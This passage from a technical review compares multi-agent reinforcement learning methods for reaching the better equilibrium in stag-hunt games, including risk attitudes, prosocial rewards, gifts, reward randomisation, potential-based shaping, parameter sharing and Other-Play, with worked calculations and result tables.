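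The experiments used a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, with hares near the starting positions and stags in the corners. After each agent picks up a stag or a hare, the agents can meet to collect rewards. Each receives 4 if both have stags and 2 if both have hares. If only one has a stag, that agent receives 0 and the other receives 2. Each episode lasts 75 steps, which is long enough for several meetings. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, using a fixed list of 200 features instead of a deep network.

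A parameter τ sets the degree of risk aversion, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. A larger τ means more risk aversion in the definitions but less in the descriptions of the experiments. Under the second reading, the results match the theory. Agents with τ of at most 0.05 settled on hare and earned a team return near 20, while those with τ of at least 0.5 settled on stag and earned close to 60. The risk-neutral and Nash versions also learned to hunt stag, with returns in between.

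A smaller change in risk attitude can alter the better reply in this game than in the running stag hunt. Because the threshold here is exactly 0.5, even slight risk aversion makes hare the better reply to a partner who chooses stag half the time. The experiment is evidence that risk aversion can keep agents from reaching the better equilibrium. It doesn't show whether changing risk attitude could lead agents to stag when they would otherwise settle on hare, because the risk-neutral agents already reached stag.

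The benefit of risk aversion appeared when the researchers made the partner repeat one fixed action on a share δ of steps. The most averse agents kept most of their return as δ grew, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. But this measure compares each agent with its own undisturbed return, so a team that earns 60 can lose half of it and still be ahead of one that keeps all of its 20. In a single round with these payoffs, hunting stag earns more on average than hunting hare until the partner fails half the time.

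Overcooked gives stronger support for risk aversion, because the cautious agents there lost little performance in self-play. With δ at 0.3, moderately averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while the risk-neutral, Nash and least averse agents kept less than 40%. When paired with unfamiliar Nash agents, some averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. But both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so that difference must come from the extra rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It reflects which cook did more of the rewarded work, and is a weaker measure of how well the pair cooperated. All the training used a single seed, so the results may partly reflect chance.

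### Damping the update instead of the return

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) argues that caution about returns is the wrong way to protect cooperation between agents. If an agent subtracts β standard deviations from the average return of hunting, its threshold for hunting rises. In the running game with β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.9, where hunting returns 3.6 on average with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the partner's probability of hunting fell from 95% to 85%, the agent would switch to hare, although hunting still pays more on average.

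Their alternative applies caution to the learning update. The agent tracks how often its partner hunts, p̂, and multiplies each update from hunting by

1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates from hunting hare stay the same. With a positive β, the agent learns less from hunting stag when its partner is unpredictable, so a few accidental defections do less damage.

Ganguly and colleagues state that this lowers the threshold by roughly β p*(1 − p*)/(h − g), or from 0.75 to 0.70 in the running game with β = 1. The actual change depends on the baseline, the average of past payoffs that the agent subtracts from each new one. If the baseline is still 4 after a long period of joint hunting, the threshold is 0.70. If it matches the agent's current average payoff, the damping slows learning but leaves the threshold at 0.75. If it is only 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.77. The method can therefore help agents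 keep hunting after a disturbance, but there is little reason to expect it to help them start. Two of the paper's three example thresholds don't follow from its formula. For a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the formula gives 0.68, but the paper reports 0.58.

The experiments are hard to interpret because the labels for β change. The theory treats positive β as cautious and negative β as risk-seeking, while the main experiment mostly uses the opposite labels. There, agents with β = 1 hunted more than 92% of the time even with heavy noise in the partner's strategy. Agents with β = −1 hunted about 10% of the time, and ordinary PPO agents about 63% to 75%. In a separate sweep of risk settings, the ones that failed were β = 1 and β = 2, where cooperation fell to about 0.5 at 40% partner noise. With β = −1, it stayed above 0.9. The results would be consistent if the sweep applied β to returns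 and the main experiment applied it to updates. This seems likely, since the paper presents the sweep as evidence against caution about returns.

A more basic limitation of the main experiment is that the partner did not learn. It drew a new random strategy at every step, so on average it hunted stag about half the time. In any stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant, the best reply to that partner is hare. An agent that keeps hunting stag is persistent, but it has no cooperation to preserve because its partner is acting randomly.

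### What each attitude costs

The table shows the trade-off in the running game. It lists what an agent earns per round if its partner hunts at a fixed rate that the agent knows.

| Partner hunts | Risk-seeking, β = 1 | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the partner has stopped learning and the agent is right about how it behaves, the risk-neutral agent never earns less than the others on average, because it maximises the average. Risk-seeking helps only while the partner is still learning, because an agent that hunts early can make hunting worthwhile for its partner. Risk aversion helps when the agent is wrong about its partner. If the agent believes its partner hunts 90% of the time but the true rate is 40%, the averse agent gets 3, while the other two average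 1.6.

This favours a schedule like Liu and Fang's, in which agents seek risk early in training and maximise average return later. Such a schedule is safe only if the agents stop making many mistakes. In the populations that Mohammadi and colleagues studied, occasional mistakes continue indefinitely, so agents that became risk-neutral would eventually go back to hunting hare.

Human partners may be more cautious than any of these agents. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models people with prospect theory, in which losses from a reference point weigh more than equal gains. Suppose a person takes the certain 3 from hare as the reference point, so that a successful hunt gains 1 and a lone hunt loses 3. With typical parameter values, including a weight of 2.25 on losses, the threshold is 0.86, even without the theory's adjustment for how people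 misjudge probabilities. An agent trained with risk-neutral partners could therefore act as if a person will hunt when that person would still take hare.

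## Prosocial rewards, gifts and reward shaping

Optimism and risk-seeking change how an agent weighs its own payoffs. A designer can also change the rewards, for instance by giving each agent a share of its partner's. The prosocial agents of Peysakhovich and Lerer, introduced earlier, give weight 1 − α to their own reward and α to their partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weights the two rewards equally, and one with α = 1 counts only its partner's reward.

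In the running stag hunt, this changes the agent's objective only when the two choices differ, because agents that make the same choice get the same payoff. A lone hunter's objective rises from 0 to 3α, since its partner gets 3. For an agent that takes hare beside a hunter, the objective falls from 3 to 3 − 3α. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is worth 4p + 3α(1 − p) and hare is worth 3 − 3αp. These are equal at

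p* = 0.75 × (1 − α).

With α = 0.5 the threshold is therefore 0.375 instead of 0.75.

If both agents have α = 0.5, they share a single objective, worth 4 for joint stag, 3 for joint hare and 1.5 for a mismatch. Deviating from joint stag now loses 2.5 and deviating from joint hare loses 1.5, so stag is risk-dominant. The same holds for two fully prosocial agents in every symmetric stag hunt, because a mismatch is worth (g + c)/2 to both of them and they therefore lose more by deviating from the better equilibrium. In the running game, stag is risk-dominant whenever both agents have α above 1/3.

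Joint hare is still an equilibrium, so agents that have already settled on it will stay there unless something more, such as outside payments, moves them.

### How much one prosocial agent can do

A developer often controls only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium in any generalised stag hunt, and that one sufficiently prosocial agent can be enough.

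The proof extends the earlier calculation of p*. Prosociality adds α(c − g) to the advantage of hunting over hare whatever the partner does, so the threshold becomes

p* = (m − g − α(c − g)) / (h − c + m − g).

This reaches zero at α* = (m − g)/(c − g). Above α*, the agent prefers hunting no matter what its partner does, so it learns to hunt. Its selfish partner then faces a reliable hunter and learns to hunt too.

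Suppose hares are scarce, so that two agents who both take hare get only 2 each. Then α* is 2/3, and one agent with α = 0.7 can bring a selfish learner to hunt stag. In the running game, α* is 1, and even an agent with α = 1 doesn't guarantee joint hunting. It ignores its own loss from hunting alone, but a partner that takes hare gets 3 whatever the agent does. The agent is therefore indifferent, and the pair can remain at hare. The theorem covers this case only in the weak sense that hunting is never worse for the agent.

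Prosociality still helps a great deal in the running game. Under plain gradient ascent, the boundary between the basins is the line where the two hunting probabilities add up to the sum of the two thresholds.

| α of the two agents | Thresholds | Starts that reach stag | Outcome if both start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 12.5% | hare |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.75 | 38% | hare |
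| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.75 | 72% | stag |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 72% | stag |

A pair that starts at 0.5 reaches stag if the two values of α add up to more than 2/3. One agent's α can meet this condition alone, but that agent must then give more weight to its partner's reward than to its own.

The theorem extends to games with more actions if every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt. The game with two hunting spots doesn't qualify, because the spots are equally good.

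### Experiments with prosocial agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared agents with α = 0 and α = 0.5. Their matrix game gave a reward of 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, and they varied the loss from hunting alone. Being prosocial halves the threshold in this game, so the threshold stays below one half no matter how large the loss is. In training with softmax policy gradient, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, but did not guarantee joint hunting. The table above shows a wider gap between one and two prosocial agents in the running game, so the small gap here probably depends on the payoffs and starting policies.

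They then placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action to play with all its neighbours. In a star network, where the outer agents play only with the central one, making just the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence. With the running game's payoffs, a selfish agent with four neighbours does no better by hunting than by taking hare, even if three of them hunt.

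The weakest-link game was harder still. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each gets A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Even when all five were prosocial and A was high, they coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 5.

A short calculation suggests why. If the other four choose at random, raising effort from 4 to 5 helps only if all four choose 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. The extra effort is therefore worthwhile for a selfish player only if A exceeds 1,296. For a player that gives half its weight to the group's average reward, the threshold is about 778. Prosociality reduces the penalty for effort in the player's objective but doesn't make the others more likely to match that effort.

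The larger experiments used convolutional networks on three games on a 5 × 5 grid, and on a version of Atari Pong that agents learned from pixels:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants and joint catches are worth 1 and 5, as in the 8 × 8 stag hunt described earlier, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses points.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to both agents.
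- In Escalation, each joint step onto the moving light earns both agents 1. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- In Escalation Pong, both agents earn 1 per hit, and an agent that misses the ball causes its partner a similar growing penalty.

Prosocial agents generally coordinated better in all four games, and higher risk led to less coordination. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but had little effect in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, if one agent waits for plants to mature, its partner can easily learn to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone during early exploration, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. When both are prosocial, each also has a reason to save the other from being gored.

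In a variant where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties, because they rarely reached it together by chance. Prosociality changes the value of hunting together, but agents still have to experience hunting together to learn that value.

### What prosociality costs

An agent with α = 0.5 gives up its own reward only when this raises the total, but it can still end up worse off if its partner doesn't learn. With a partner that hunts half the time no matter what the agent does, the agent hunts and averages 2, although choosing hare would give it 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend selfish play when the partner is not adaptive enough. They also warn that adding a partner's rewards to the agent's own can make the learning signal noisier and slow training when the agent has little influence on those rewards.

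A prosocial agent with a selfish partner loses more in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. An agent with α = 0.5 always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total reward whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect, so the prosocial agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. If both agents maximise the sum of rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán stresses that they are then playing a different game.

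In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward sharing a group needs to cooperate. They trained agents selfishly, then made them exchange a growing part of their rewards. Each agent kept a fraction s and divided the rest equally among the others. In one of the seven-agent games, the group's average reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. The group cooperated fully at s = 0.29, well short of equal sharing (s = 1/7, or about 0.14), with each agent still weighting its own reward about 2.5 times as heavily as any one partner's.

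The stag hunt used as the running example doesn't meet their definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total reward whatever the other agents do. If one agent takes hare, the other lowers the total from 6 to 3 by hunting stag instead of taking hare, so joint hare remains stable even when the agents fully share their rewards.

Guilt is a more selective form of concern for others. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) has an agent estimate what its partner expects to earn and lose θ times any shortfall. If the partner in the running game expects 3 and θ is 1, the threshold falls to 3/7, or 0.43. A large θ can remove the hare equilibrium, but only if an agent taking hare earns more when its partner hunts than when its partner also takes hare. In the running game it gets 3 either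 way, so its partner cannot reduce any guilt towards it by hunting.

### Gifts between selfish agents

Prosocial training requires someone who can set an agent's rewards. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) instead kept the agents selfish and let them give reward to each other. In the running game, each agent would choose between stag and hare and decide whether to give its partner an amount γ, which makes four actions. Each agent's payoff is the usual one, minus any gift it makes and plus any gift it receives.

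In a one-shot game, giving a gift lowers the giver's payoff by γ whatever the partner does, so every action with a gift is worse than the same action without it. The game with gifts therefore has the same pure equilibria as the original, and nobody gives anything in them. Gifts can affect the outcome only by changing the path that learning takes.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit as a reduction in the recipient's risk. This can't be the direct mechanism in a one-shot game, because the recipient keeps the gift whether it hunts or not. The gift depends only on the partner's action, so it leaves the recipient's incentives unchanged, as did the 100 added earlier whenever the partner hunted. The effect must come from the extra actions available to the giver, which resemble the option of staying in camp.

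Suppose both agents follow replicator dynamics with γ = 10. Each starts by hunting without a gift 50% of the time, hunting with a gift 10%, taking hare without a gift 10% and taking hare with a gift 30%. They hunt 60% of the time in total, which would normally lead to hare. But they quickly abandon gifts, which leaves them hunting about five times as often as they take hare, so they reach stag. The opposite can also happen. If each agent starts by hunting without a gift 50% of the time, hunting with a gift 30% and taking hare without a gift 20%, they hunt 80% of the time in total, which is above the threshold for reaching stag, but they end at hare.

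Wang and colleagues computed basins using softmax policy gradient, which adds a further effect. While agents still give gifts that reduce their own reward, both actions without gifts have a higher expected reward than the policy's average, and the more likely of the two gains the most probability. This pushes agents further towards whichever of stag or hare they already favour. If the threshold is high, most starting policies lead to hare without gifting, so the effect can switch more of them to stag than to hare. In the numerical analysis, gifting enlarged the stag basin at every risk level tested, and larger gifts generally enlarged it more.

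They also trained deep Q-networks 1,024 times per game with γ = 10. Joint hunting earned a reward of 2, foraging earned 1, and a lone hunter got −2, −6 or −10. The −2 version is the running game with 2 subtracted from every payoff.

| Game | Threshold | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter gets −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter gets −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
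| Lone hunter gets −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6, three connected agents | 0.88 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6, four connected agents | 0.88 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6, ten repeated rounds | 0.88 in one round | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts help most where the risk is high, and they don't help with the running game's threshold. With gifts, the two-agent success rates are almost the same at all three risk levels, and close to the 25% that would result if each agent came to favour one action at random. This suggests that gifts mainly weaken the influence of the payoffs on early learning, without making agents favour stag.

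Gifts can do more in the repeated game, where agents see their partner's last action and can reward the partner for hunting. A payment that depends on the recipient's action directly changes the recipient's incentives. If an agent in the running game received 1.5 from its partner every time it hunted, its threshold would fall to 0.375, the same value as with α = 0.5.

*History Matters* (2026) tested transfers of this type in a game where two Q-learners take turns deciding whether to help each other. After 5,000 episodes without transfers, both refused to help. With contracts that transferred reward in exchange for help, they cooperated fully. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) also uses gifts from a fixed budget, so giving does not reduce the giver's own reward. The proof that giving is always worse does not apply to these gifts,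 so agents may keep giving after training.

### Training in altered versions of the game

Reward randomisation, which Tang and colleagues introduced, changes the payoffs only for part of the training. It has three steps:

1. Draw several altered reward functions and train a separate pair of agents on each.
2. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best.
3. Continue training that pair with the original rewards.

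Suppose each altered game has two actions and four payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In about a quarter of these games, hunting is better whatever the partner does, so both agents always learn to hunt. Another quarter are coordination games, where by symmetry half of the starting policies lead to joint hunting. A single draw therefore produces a pair of hunters with probability 3/8, and ten draws produce at least one pair 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues state a slightly higher bound, 1 − 0.6^N for N draws, but it counts some games in which both agents initially move towards hunting and then end up choosing different actions.

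The success rate of training first in an altered game does not depend on the original payoffs. In the harshest stag hunt, where a lone hunter gets −100, gradient ascent reaches stag from only 0.02% of random starts, so a batch of ten restarts would succeed about one time in 500. Agents trained in an altered game avoid this problem because they enter the original game already hunting stag, well inside the region from which gradient ascent reaches that equilibrium.

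For larger games, the method keeps the same rewarded events and changes only the size of each reward. Monster-Hunt has the three rewards described earlier, except that the penalty for meeting the monster alone is 2 instead of 10. Agents trained in altered games with no reward for apples and no penalty for meeting the monster alone waited for it together in one place. After further training with the original rewards, they learned to meet first and then approach it together. They earned clearly more reward than agents trained with ordinary policy gradient, shared rewards or several exploration methods, over three seeds.

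A harder test used Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents could surround scripted cells together, but the larger agent could also eat its partner. Agents lost reward for losing mass in the standard version but not in the aggressive version. The table gives average rewards.

| Training | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Several ordinary runs, best one kept | 3.8 | 3.3 |
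| Ordinary rewards with an exploration bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best altered game, before further training | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same agents after further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Fully sharing rewards was the best alteration in the standard version. In the aggressive version, it led the smaller agent to wait in a corner for its partner to eat it. The best alteration there kept rewards separate and removed the bonus for eating the partner, so a designer who tried only prosocial rewards would have missed it.

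The method needs many training runs, a reward made of a few adjustable parts and a way to rank the results, but it also produces a varied set of partners. In Monster-Hunt, an agent trained against a mixture of these partners learned to hunt with those that hunted and to eat apples when paired with those that did not. This adaptation reduces the risk of exploitation.

### Shaping that preserves the equilibria

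Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning, and careless bonuses can create new equilibria. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s of the game, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and Φ is unrelated to the potential of a potential game. Over an episode, the Φ of each later state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so no agent's best reply changes and the Nash equilibria stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) added a converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for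 General-Sum Stochastic Games*: for any state-based bonus without this form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

Potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria but can change which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a Q-learner with this shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s), so shaping amounts to choosing a different starting point. This affects only the speed of learning for a single learner that is sure to find the best policy, but it can put several learners in another equilibrium's basin of attraction.

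They demonstrated this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe state worth 9 and a risky one. In the risky state, both agents get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, Q-learners without shaping reached the best outcome 72% of the time. Q-learners shaped with a potential that rose towards successful coordination reached it every time. When the potential was highest at the mismatch, they never reached it and settled on the safe state instead. Even this misleading potential couldn't make them keep mismatching, because the mismatch isn't an equilibrium. Agents given a bonus that wasn't potential-based did learn to mismatch.

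In the one-shot running game, potential-based shaping has no effect, because there is only one state and both actions get the same extra reward. It could matter if the hunt took several steps. With a high potential at the stag's clearing, an agent would gain a reward for arriving and lose it when the hunt ended. Early in training, the agent would learn about the gain sooner than the loss, so it would visit the clearing more often.

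*ARMS* (2026) gives another condition for preserving equilibria in deterministic environments, which is that the new rewards rank outcomes in the same order as the old ones. Rewards that meet this condition can still change which equilibrium learners select. In the running game, raising a lone hunter's payoff from 0 to 2.5 leaves the order unchanged but makes stag risk-dominant, as shown earlier.

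A designer can use this freedom to steer learners towards a better equilibrium. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed potential may lead agents to a worse one. It therefore optimises the shaping function, searching among those that preserve the equilibria for the one under which the learners reach the best outcome. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists shaping for agents with only partly shared interests as an open problem, and notes that arbitrary bonuses for individual agents can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions.

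## Shared parameters and symmetry constraints

Developers often train one network to control every agent, a design called parameter sharing. The network learns from all the agents' experience, which saves data and computation. Parameter sharing also limits which policies the agents can have, and therefore which equilibria they can reach.

### One network in the running stag hunt

If one network controls both agents in the stag hunt example, both hunt with the same probability x. Every policy then lies on the diagonal of the square, where x = y, and there are no split starts.

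Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that when each agent keeps its own reward, the update has the same effect, on average, as picking one agent at random and improving that agent's reward while the others keep the current policy. When the partner hunts with probability x, the slope of an agent's payoff is 4x − 3, so the threshold is still 0.75.

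If both agents receive the average of their two rewards, as prosocial agents with α = 0.5 do, that average is 4x² + 3(1 − x). Its slope is 8x − 3, so the threshold is again 0.375. At x = 0.5, an agent that hunts slightly more often on its own lowers its own reward, but both agents gain if they both hunt more often. A shared network trained on individual rewards follows the slope for one agent changing alone, even though every update changes both agents.

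The table shows how often plain gradient ascent reaches stag from a uniformly random start, and where it leads from 0.5.

| | Individual rewards | Averaged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | 12.5%; hare from 0.5 | 72%; stag from 0.5 |
| **One shared network** | 25%; hare from 0.5 | 62.5%; stag from 0.5 |

Sharing the network replaces two random starting probabilities with one but, unlike sharing the reward, does not change the threshold. Having a single starting probability makes stag more likely when the threshold is above one half and less likely when it is below.

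Vadori and colleagues also prove that a shared network gets close to an equilibrium in finitely many updates. Their main condition is that some measure of skill must rise whenever a new policy does better against the current policy than the current policy does against itself. In the running game, the distance between x and 0.75 is such a measure. It rises whether the network moves towards stag or hare, so the theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't determine which equilibrium the network approaches.

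### Equilibria that need different roles

Suppose catching the stag requires one agent to drive it and the other to wait in ambush. Each gets 4 if they take different roles and 0 if they choose the same one, while hunting hare still gives 3. Two separate networks can learn one role each. A shared network gives both agents the same action probabilities, so they take different roles at most half the time and average at most 2 from hunting stag. Joint hare is therefore the only equilibrium a shared network can represent.

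Researchers usually study this problem in the XOR game, where two agents both get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. A shared policy that picks the first action with probability θ earns 2θ(1 − θ), which is at most 0.5. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that agents can learn the best outcome with separate policies but not with a shared one. The loss can grow quickly with the number of agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game in which the first half of the agents must all choose one action and the second half the other. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of the maximum with n agents, or about 0.2% with ten.

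These results assume that the agents receive the same observations. In many tasks, the agents' positions or observations differ enough for one network to give them different roles. Where they don't, the developer can add a label, usually the agent's index, to each observation, as *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The network can then give the agents different roles, but it still has to learn to use the labels.

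*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on two repeated games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
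| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Parameter sharing solves the problem of getting a team to agree on one action, because every agent runs the same policy. When agents need different actions, sharing hurts performance, and agent labels recover only a small part of the loss. Tessera and colleagues trace this to conflicting gradients, where an update that helps one agent specialise undoes another agent's specialisation. A network given only the label, without observations, had almost no such conflict and did better. Their own method uses a second network to turn each label into a separate set of policy weights. On a task where four agents have to spread out, it did as well as giving each agent its own network.

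The problem doesn't always arise. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) trains one labelled network to drive several vehicles, and reports no sign in simulation that sharing made the policies worse. Developers of language-model teams must also decide whether to share parameters. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework, supports one model for all roles, a separate model for each role, or a shared model for each group of related roles. Separate models can specialise more but need more memory and computation.

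Agents without labels can also use random numbers to divide the roles. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) have each agent draw a number at every step and broadcast it. When the shared network chooses an agent's action, it ignores agents with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number acts independently and the others can work around it. This method always succeeded in the XOR game with two or three agents. Ordinary shared networks succeeded half the time with two agents when they sampled their actions, and never when each agent took its most probable action. Random noise inside the network did not help, because the agents also need to know how their numbers compare. With five agents, the method failed to learn, since random play rarely produces five different actions.

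### Does sharing a network harm cooperation?

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) argue that exploration can break cooperation when agents share a policy. They placed 900 agents on a grid, and each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. When one network controlled all the agents, cooperation fell steadily as they explored more during training. When ten networks each controlled a random group of agents, the pattern was less consistent, and the range of payoffs that met their criterion for cooperation partly recovered at high exploration.

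However, the criterion was 55% cooperation for the single network and 15% for the ten networks, because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. The experiment therefore suggests that limiting sharing changes how agents respond to exploration, but not that it makes them more cooperative. It also doesn't test equilibrium selection in a stag hunt, since defecting in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma gives a higher reward whatever the partner does.

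### When a symmetric optimum is an equilibrium

Common-payoff games have a stronger guarantee. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers teams whose interchangeable members all use the same strategy. A strategy is locally optimal if no small change made by all these members together raises the team's payoff. The paper proves that every locally optimal strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the payoff by changing alone, even by a large amount.

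The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the payoff by switching to action a. Now let all n agents move a small probability ε to a. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's choice is proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes several is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes. This small shared change therefore raises the team's payoff, so the original strategy was not locally optimal.

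The guaranteed equilibrium can still be a poor one for the team. In the running game with averaged rewards, joint hare is a local optimum because the slope 8x − 3 is negative at x = 0. It is therefore an equilibrium by the theorem, although joint stag gives a higher reward.

Even the best symmetric strategy can earn less than a strategy that assigns agents different roles. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. If each robot chose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time, so they do better if all choose a.

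The theorem also doesn't cover several agents changing in different ways. In another example, two taxis can each serve passengers going home or passengers going to work. The team gets 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing its coin, the team averages 1.5 whatever the other does, so this is an equilibrium. But if one taxi starts to favour home passengers even slightly, the other does better by always serving work passengers, and the two can then shift further in opposite directions, towards a payoff of 2.

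Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum is stable under small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. In games with random payoffs, the best symmetric solution they found involved randomness, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Retraining one agent alone cannot raise the payoff, so a developer who wants to improve such a team after shared training has to update at least two agents.

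### Training with relabelled partners

A shared network can make all the drivers in one training run keep left, but another run may still produce drivers who keep right. Other-Play, the training method from the lever games, tries to prevent this by relabelling each agent's partner at random. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, maximise

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ,

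where J is the expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode.

A common-payoff version of the stag hunt with two hunting spots shows what this costs. Both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | North | South | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
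| **North** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **South** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Hunters trained together in ordinary self-play can earn 4 by settling on one spot, but two hunters trained separately choose the same spot only half the time and average 2. Under Other-Play, a pair that always hunts in the north also averages 2, because half of the relabellings send one agent south. Hare has no equivalent action to swap with, so it earns 3 under any relabelling. The best Other-Play policy is therefore hare, which earns 3 instead of 4 in self-play and 3 instead of 2 in cross-play.

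Other-Play still has an equilibrium selection problem. If both agents start by choosing each action a third of the time, each spot has an expected payoff of 4/3 and hare has an expected payoff of 1. The agents then move away from hare and end up choosing between the spots at random, for an average payoff of 2. They settle on hare only if they start by choosing it more than 40% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, where swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs with three seeds each. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score fell only from 23.97 to 23.93. When the networks also learned to predict which cards were playable, the cross-play score was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

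Twenty members of a board game club also played with an Other-Play agent and a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small and used only one agent of each kind, but it suggests that avoiding arbitrary colour conventions can also help agents play with people.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play leaves the network to learn the symmetry from examples. An equivariant network has it built in, so relabelling what the agent observes relabels its choice in the same way. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turn any network ψ into an equivariant one by averaging:

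S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum over g in G of g⁻¹ψ(gx).

G is a group of relabellings, which means that combining any two of them, or undoing one, gives another relabelling in G. The network processes each relabelled copy gx of the observation x, and the program undoes the relabelling on each output before averaging. If a network in the game above scores north at 5, south at 1 and hare at 4, averaging gives 3, 3 and 4, so an agent that would have hunted in the north takes hare instead.

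Developers can apply this averaging to agents that are already trained. Hanabi has 120 colour relabellings, so Muglich and colleagues averaged over sets of five or ten to save computation. The table gives cross-play scores before and after averaging over ten.

| Training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, the self-play method Hu and colleagues started from | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
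| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
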